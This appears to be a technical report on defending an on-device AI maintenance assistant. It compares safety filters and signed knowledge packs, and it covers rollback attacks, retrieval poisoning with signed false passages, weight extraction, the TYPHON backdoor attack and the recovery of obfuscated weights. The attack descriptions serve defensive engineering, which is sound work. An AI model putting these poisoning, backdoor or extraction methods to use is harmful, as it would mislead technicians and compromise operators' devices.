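When the factory tablet answers a question with its own model, there is no distant machine to check, but the tablet has to run both the assistant and its defences. These share memory with other apps, and every extra model call uses battery power and keeps the technician waiting. The connection may drop for hours, and an attacker may have physical access to the tablet. Sen and Dasgupta add that firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, may go unpatched for long periods.

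### A memory budget for the tablet

Three billion weights at 4 bits each take up 1.5 GB. The model also stores intermediate results for every token it has processed. If it has 36 layers and stores 512 numbers per layer at 2 bytes each, it uses 36 × 512 × 2 = 36,864 bytes per token, or about 0.15 GB for 4,096 tokens. The assistant therefore needs at least 1.65 GB of memory.

Measurements on real devices suggest that this is a reasonable minimum. *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets* (2024) found that models running on the processors of six mobile devices needed only slightly more memory than their weights take up. A 7-billion-parameter model used about 3.8 GB. In *MobiBench* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model used 997 MB, so using even a small general-purpose model as a safety filter would increase the tablet's memory budget by more than half.

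Purpose-built filters vary much more in size. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes one with only 15 million parameters. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes one of Meta's filters, compressed to 440 MB. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) trains two larger ones for agents that operate a phone by tapping its screen.

| Filter | Memory added | Assistant and filter together | Time per check |
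|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | About 0.06 GB at 32 bits | 1.7 GB | 0.135 seconds on average |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.44 GB | 2.1 GB | Up to 2.5 seconds before the first token |
| MobileGrail, 1.6 billion parameters | 1.2 GB | 2.8 GB | 5.6 seconds (median) |
| MobileGrail, 2 billion parameters | 3.9 GB | 5.6 GB | 4.7 seconds (median) |

The figures for the two smaller filters cover only their weights, while MobileGrail's are the peak memory of the running program. All the times come from phones or phone processors.

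### What the filters catch

LiteLMGuard decides whether the assistant should answer a question. It correctly classified 94% of the harmful prompts in Nakka and colleagues' filtering tests, but those tests included no harmless prompts, so they do not measure how often it blocks legitimate questions. On a separate dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, it misjudged 2.25%. Because the filter is independent of the main model, it still works if quantization has made that model harmful. But it reads only the question, so a tampered model could still give a dangerous answer to a technician's harmless question about a relay.

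Llama Guard can also check the reply. Fedorov and colleagues shrank it by removing a quarter of its layers, storing its weights at 4 bits and cutting its output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 needed for its classifications. The last step saved 131 MB. The compressed filter wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless English examples and 13.5% of German ones. At the English rate, a shift with 50 harmless exchanges would produce about four false alarms. The uncompressed 8-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 4.0% and 3.2%, respectively, but takes up 14.9 GB.

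MobileGrail checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Its input includes the current screen and at most three earlier steps, but the user's request may have come well before those. It therefore keeps short notes on what the user has authorized, which instructions came from untrusted text on the screen, and which operations the agent has completed. In a test with 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorized and one not, a version with these notes judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, compared with 7 without the notes on authorization.

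The compressed 2-billion-parameter version caught 71.4% of violations and wrongly interrupted 14.3% of legitimate tasks. The paper's headline figure of 76.2% is for an uncompressed version with further training. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in the cloud, caught 95.5% and interrupted 7.6%, but the device has to send it every screen. Gemini took 5.1 seconds per check and the local filter was no slower, but the local filter would still add about 47 seconds to a task with ten actions.

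In a live test of 110 tasks, the uncompressed filter reduced fully successful attacks on an agent from 13 to 3. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that the filter stops midway counts as partial. The agent also completed 58 tasks, up from 48.

The maintenance assistant has only a few tools, so it doesn't need a model that can interpret screens. A rule that the technician must approve every work order uses almost no memory.

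### Five levels of connection

A device that is rarely online still needs a way to get new manuals, which filters don't provide. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested one on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They work for a company that sells software in this area, but they used open-source programs and released their code and data.

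They sort devices into five connectivity regimes. The scheme is their own proposal, not an established standard.

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Permanent link to the cloud | Cloud, or cloud and device | The provider updates continuously | Trust in the provider and data in transit |
| C1 | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favors local work | Device, with the cloud as a fallback | Frequent synchronization | Data that leaks when the device falls back on the cloud |
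| C2 | Periodic | Device | Scheduled synchronization | Altered or outdated updates |
| C3 | No routine two-way connection | Device | Signed files over a controlled channel, such as a one-way link | Tampering in the update supply chain |
| C4 | No physical connection to outside networks | Device | Staff carry files in and check them before use | Insiders, removable media and hidden channels |

The factory tablet is at C1 when it can send hard questions to the cloud and at C2 in a pump house without reception. It would be at C3 or C4 in a plant that forbids outside connections. Federated learning suits C1 and C2 but is impractical at C4, because it needs repeated exchanges between devices and a server.

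### Signed knowledge packs

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose knowledge packs for devices that are mostly offline. Each pack contains documents, their search index and a signed manifest. Adding documents changes what the assistant can look up but not its weights, and the owner can withdraw one pack without affecting the others.

The test pack contained 950 passages from Wikipedia. Turning them into vectors took the Pi 28.8 minutes, about 390,000 times as long as the 4.4 milliseconds it needed to check the signature and hashes of a finished pack. Loading the pack took another 2.7 seconds, so it makes sense for the publisher to build the index on a faster machine and for the device only to check it.

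A valid signature does not make an update safe to install. Suppose pack 12 gives a wrong overload setting and pack 13 corrects it. The publisher really did sign pack 12, so an attacker who kept a copy can put it back on the tablet. This is called a rollback attack. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared a basic verifier, which checks only signatures and hashes, with a layered one that also checks four other things:

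- The pack's version number must be higher than that of the installed pack.
- The pack must not have expired.
- The publisher must not have revoked the key that signed it.
- The pack's index must come from the embedding model installed on the device. Vectors from different models are not comparable, so a search with the wrong one could return irrelevant passages.

They tried nine attacks. The basic verifier accepted six of them, and the layered one rejected all nine.

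| Attack | Basic verifier | Check that stops it in the layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejects | List of trusted keys |
| Altered passage | Rejects | Hash |
| Index from another build | Rejects | Hash |
| Older pack | Accepts | Version number |
| Current version issued again | Accepts | Version number |
| Expired pack | Accepts | Expiry date |
| Pack for another embedding model | Accepts | Compatibility |
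| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepts | Revocation |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current key | Accepts | Signature check with the named key only |

The last attack exposed a flaw in the researchers' own code. The device kept the publisher's current key and an older, revoked one. The first layered verifier accepted a signature that matched either key, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. Someone with the old key could sign a pack with it and name the current key in the manifest, and the pack would pass both checks. The researchers found the mistake during a review, changed the program to verify the signature only with the key that the manifest names, and repeated all the tests.

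The extra checks add almost no time, since the layered verifier took 4.55 milliseconds and the basic one 4.53. But they depend on information that the device has to protect. An attacker who can reset the stored version number can install an old pack, and one who can set back the clock can make an expired pack look current. Version checks also can't detect that someone is withholding newer packs. A tablet at C4 would keep accepting a stolen key until someone brought in an updated list of revoked keys. The study did not test attacks on the stored version number or the clock, or a power failure halfway through an update.

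### A signed pack with false content

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tested what happens if the publisher signs a poisoned pack. They chose 30 questions that a 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each one they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a false answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the result with the publisher's current key.

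Both verifiers correctly accepted the pack, since it was new, compatible and properly signed. On average, the poisoned passages filled 2.9 of the 3 places in the model's input. Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the false answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one.

Three later checks hardly helped. One measures how similar the best passage is to the question, and the poisoned passages scored higher than genuine ones usually do because they repeated the question. The other two look for the answer's wording in the passages and test whether a passage supports the answer. They stopped only one of the 14 false answers, because the passages did contain and support the false claims.

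The test favoured the attacker. Poison made up almost 14% of the finished pack, and an editor might have noticed its repetitive passages. The study did not look for the smallest dose that works. Still, the result shows that the factory should focus on reviewing new passages before it signs the pack. Reviewing 150 passages at one minute each would take two and a half hours, and that one review protects every tablet that receives the pack.

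### What the answer checks cost

The Pi study also measured how well such checks deal with honest mistakes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis asked 300 questions: 100 that the pack could answer, 100 on subjects it covered but that its passages were not supposed to answer, and 100 about articles they had left out. They told the model to answer only from the retrieved passages and otherwise to decline. They then added the following checks:

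1. An output validator treats a reply as a refusal if it contains a source number but no answer.
2. A score gate withholds the answer if the best passage's cosine similarity to the question is below a threshold, which averaged 0.50.
3. An entailment verifier, a separate small model, estimates whether a passage supports the answer.

The researchers set the gate's threshold so that at least 90% of answerable questions should pass on average. They took the similarity scores of n answerable test questions and chose the score at this position, counting from the lowest:

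position = 0.1 × (n + 1), rounded down

With 50 test questions, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the test questions. It covers how many questions pass and does not ensure that the answers are right.

The table shows the results with three retrieved passages. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected answer.

| Model size | Answerable questions answered correctly | Wrong share of answers, no added checks | With validator | With validator and gate | Median time | Energy per question |
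|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 27% | 81% | 46% | 43% | 10 seconds | 77 joules |
| 3 billion | 75% | 39% | 38% | 37% | 22 seconds | 174 joules |
| 7 billion | 75% | 36% | 29% | 24% | 50 seconds | 399 joules |

The second column shows the correct answers before the gate withheld some of them. The gate reduced the share of correct answers by 8 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 7 for the largest model.

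The validator helped the smallest model less than it appears to, because it removed no false statements. The model gave 27 correct answers, 23 wrong ones and 90 replies with no answer text. Its error rate is 81% (113 of 140) if the empty replies count as wrong, and 46% (23 of 50) if they count as refusals. The validator does take almost no time, and it did not discard any correct answers.

The score gate works well when the pack doesn't cover a subject. In repeated tests on held-out questions, it rejected 88% of those about missing articles but only 28% of the unanswerable ones on subjects the pack did cover. If the manual covers last year's pump and the technician asks about this year's, the best passage will look relevant even though its overload setting is wrong for the new pump. The largest model gave 23 answers to such questions, and 22 of them matched text in the retrieved passages,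 so checking the wording could not expose those 22.

The entailment verifier added more than two seconds per answer and lowered the two larger models' share of correct answers by another 5 to 7 percentage points. With it, they declined only 3 to 5 points more of the unanswerable questions on familiar subjects. Part of the problem was that the program that turned each question and answer into a statement for the verifier sometimes produced ungrammatical text, so a better program might improve the results.

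Energy limits how often a device can run such checks. A 30-watt-hour battery stores 108,000 joules. If the tablet used as much energy per answer as the Pi, that would be enough for about 620 answers from the 3-billion-parameter model or about 270 from the largest model.

The Pi is too slow for some defences that work on a server. RobustRAG, for instance, needs eleven model calls for ten passages, one for each passage and a final one. The Pi took about 8 seconds to answer from one passage, so ten calls in a row would take about 80 seconds before the final one. RobustRAG's guarantee would not cover the poisoned pack either, because nearly all the retrieved passages were false.

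Retrieving five passages instead of three reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers from 75% to 52% and increased its median time to answer from 22 to 36 seconds.

The Pi also needed much more memory than the budget above. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the server program used 3.8 GiB (4.1 GB) after the first question and as much as 9.4 GiB during the run. The program also cached earlier prompts, but the researchers did not measure how much of the growth came from the cache. A tablet with 8 GB would have to limit such growth.

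All these results come from one device, one family of models and one English dataset based on Wikipedia, with 100 questions of each type. The questions about missing subjects came from only seven articles. The researchers estimated energy from the board's own sensors, and they simulated the offline setting in software. A threshold of 0.50 may be wrong for pump manuals, so the contractor would have to set it again with real questions from technicians.

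### Taking and changing the weights on a device

Anyone who installs an app with an on-device model has a copy of that model. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to extract the model. An attacker can unpack the app and look for known model file types. If the file is encrypted, the attacker can run the app and copy the model from memory after the app decrypts it. An attacker can also infer parts of the model from the device's power use or from traces the model's calculations leave in the processor's cache.

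*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that an automated tool called DeMistify reused the models of 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.7%). The review also cites a large study in which advanced extraction from memory and through side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. Encryption and unusual file formats can therefore slow an attacker, but a contractor should assume that a determined attacker will get the weights.

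For the factory tablet, theft of the model matters less than tampering with it. The base model is already public, so the only secret would be any fine-tuning the contractor has done. But an attacker who can read the model may also learn how to change it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack that calculates and rewrites selected weights without training. It can add a backdoor while the model keeps working normally on other inputs. The attacker still has to get the altered file onto the technician's tablet, for example by gaining physical access to it or distributing a modified app.

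### When the model is larger than the protected memory

Secure boot makes tampering harder. When the device starts, a small program that the manufacturer built into the hardware checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The chain protects the model only if one of these trusted programs checks the model file's hash. Secure boot also doesn't detect changes an attacker makes in memory after startup.

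Many phones and boards have a trusted execution environment called Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for ordinary apps and a secure world for sensitive ones. TrustZone is awkward for protecting a language model because it can secure only a few regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken block.

Permanently reserving a block of memory leaves less for everything else. In *FlexServe* (2026), reserving 8 GB slowed a database on the same device from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Releasing the memory after every answer avoided this, but made the wait for the first token of the next answer 2.54 times as long.

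*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured where that time goes. The test model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama at 8 bits, needed 8 GB, and preparing it from scratch added 11.6 seconds. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, clearing a large enough block of memory took up to 4.2, and decrypting the weights took 0.9. Reading the file took most of the rest. If every step except starting the software shrank in proportion to the file, the tablet's 1.5 GB model would add about 4 seconds.

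TZ-LLM hides most of this delay by loading the model in the order in which it needs the layers:

1. The normal world supplies a piece of memory next to the block that is already secure.
2. It reads the next encrypted layers into that piece.
3. The secure world locks the piece and decrypts the layers.
4. The processor works on the layers that are ready while the next ones load.
5. After the answer, the secure world erases the layers and gives the memory back, starting with the last ones. It can keep the first layers so that the next answer starts sooner.

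TZ-LLM increased the wait for the first token by 5.2–28.3% on average, depending on the model and task, compared with an unprotected version that also loaded its layers this way. It slowed the following tokens by 1.3–4.9%. Its secure world can also use the board's AI accelerator. Without the accelerator, the Llama model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

This method still needs enough memory to hold the whole model while it answers. It also doesn't protect against physical attacks on the memory, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. An attacker with the tablet and the right equipment may be able to read the weights.

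Other systems keep only light calculations in the secure world and send the heavy matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor. To hide a weight matrix, the secure world first scrambles it, for example by reordering its columns and multiplying each column by a secret number. The graphics processor multiplies the input by the scrambled matrix, and the secure world unscrambles the result.

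Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that several obfuscation schemes let an attacker recover a usable copy of the model. Multiplying a column of weights by a secret number changes its length but not its direction. For example, multiplying (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), and the two columns have a cosine similarity of 1. Most private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an attacker can match each scrambled column to the public column that points in nearly the same direction. Some schemes also add secret numbers to the matrix. The attacker can undo much of this by comparing several scrambled versions, then correct the remaining errors by fine-tuning on a little data.

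Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger way to scramble the weights. In their tests, the stolen copy was only about as accurate as a model an attacker could get without seeing the weights. But they tested the scheme only against their existing attack, not one redesigned to defeat it, and their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. They also assume that the attacker reads the graphics processor's data but does not change its results, so the scheme helps keep the developer's weights secret but does not protect the technician from altered answers.

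### Where each defence belongs

The contractor can divide the work between the tablet, the preparation of the model and packs, and the times when a connection is available.

| Where or when | Defence | Cost on the tablet | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the tablet | Signature, hash, version, expiry, revocation and compatibility checks | About 5 milliseconds per update on the Pi | False content that the publisher signed |
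| On the tablet | Output validator | Almost none | Wrong answers in the right format |
| On the tablet | Score gate | Almost no time, but some correct answers | Missing facts on familiar subjects |
| On the tablet | Small prompt filter | 0.06 GB and 0.135 seconds | Bad answers to harmless questions |
| On the tablet | Secure boot with a hash check of the model | One pass through the file at startup | Changes in memory after startup |
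| Before shipping | Backdoor scans and tests of the quantized model | None | Behavior that the tests don't provoke |
| Before shipping | Review of documents before signing | None | Errors that reviewers miss |
| With a connection | Remote attestation | A short exchange with a server | Physical attacks and flaws in approved software |
| With a connection | Larger filter in the cloud | About 5 seconds per check for Gemini 3.8 Flash | The provider receives the data |
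| With a connection | Federated learning with robust aggregation | Local training and repeated exchanges | Attacks that resemble honest updates |

New packs and lists of revoked keys also need a connection or someone to deliver them by hand. The entailment verifier and MobileGrail run on small devices, but they are too slow to use at every step. An agent with more powerful tools could use these two defences only for actions that are hard to undo.

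The contractor also has to decide what happens if a pack expires on the tablet before its replacement arrives. If the assistant stops answering, an attacker can disable it by holding back updates. If it continues with a warning, the attacker can keep an outdated overload setting in use. The safer compromise may be to let the technician keep searching the old manuals, with their date on the screen, but stop the assistant from recommending settings or opening work orders until somebody installs a current pack.
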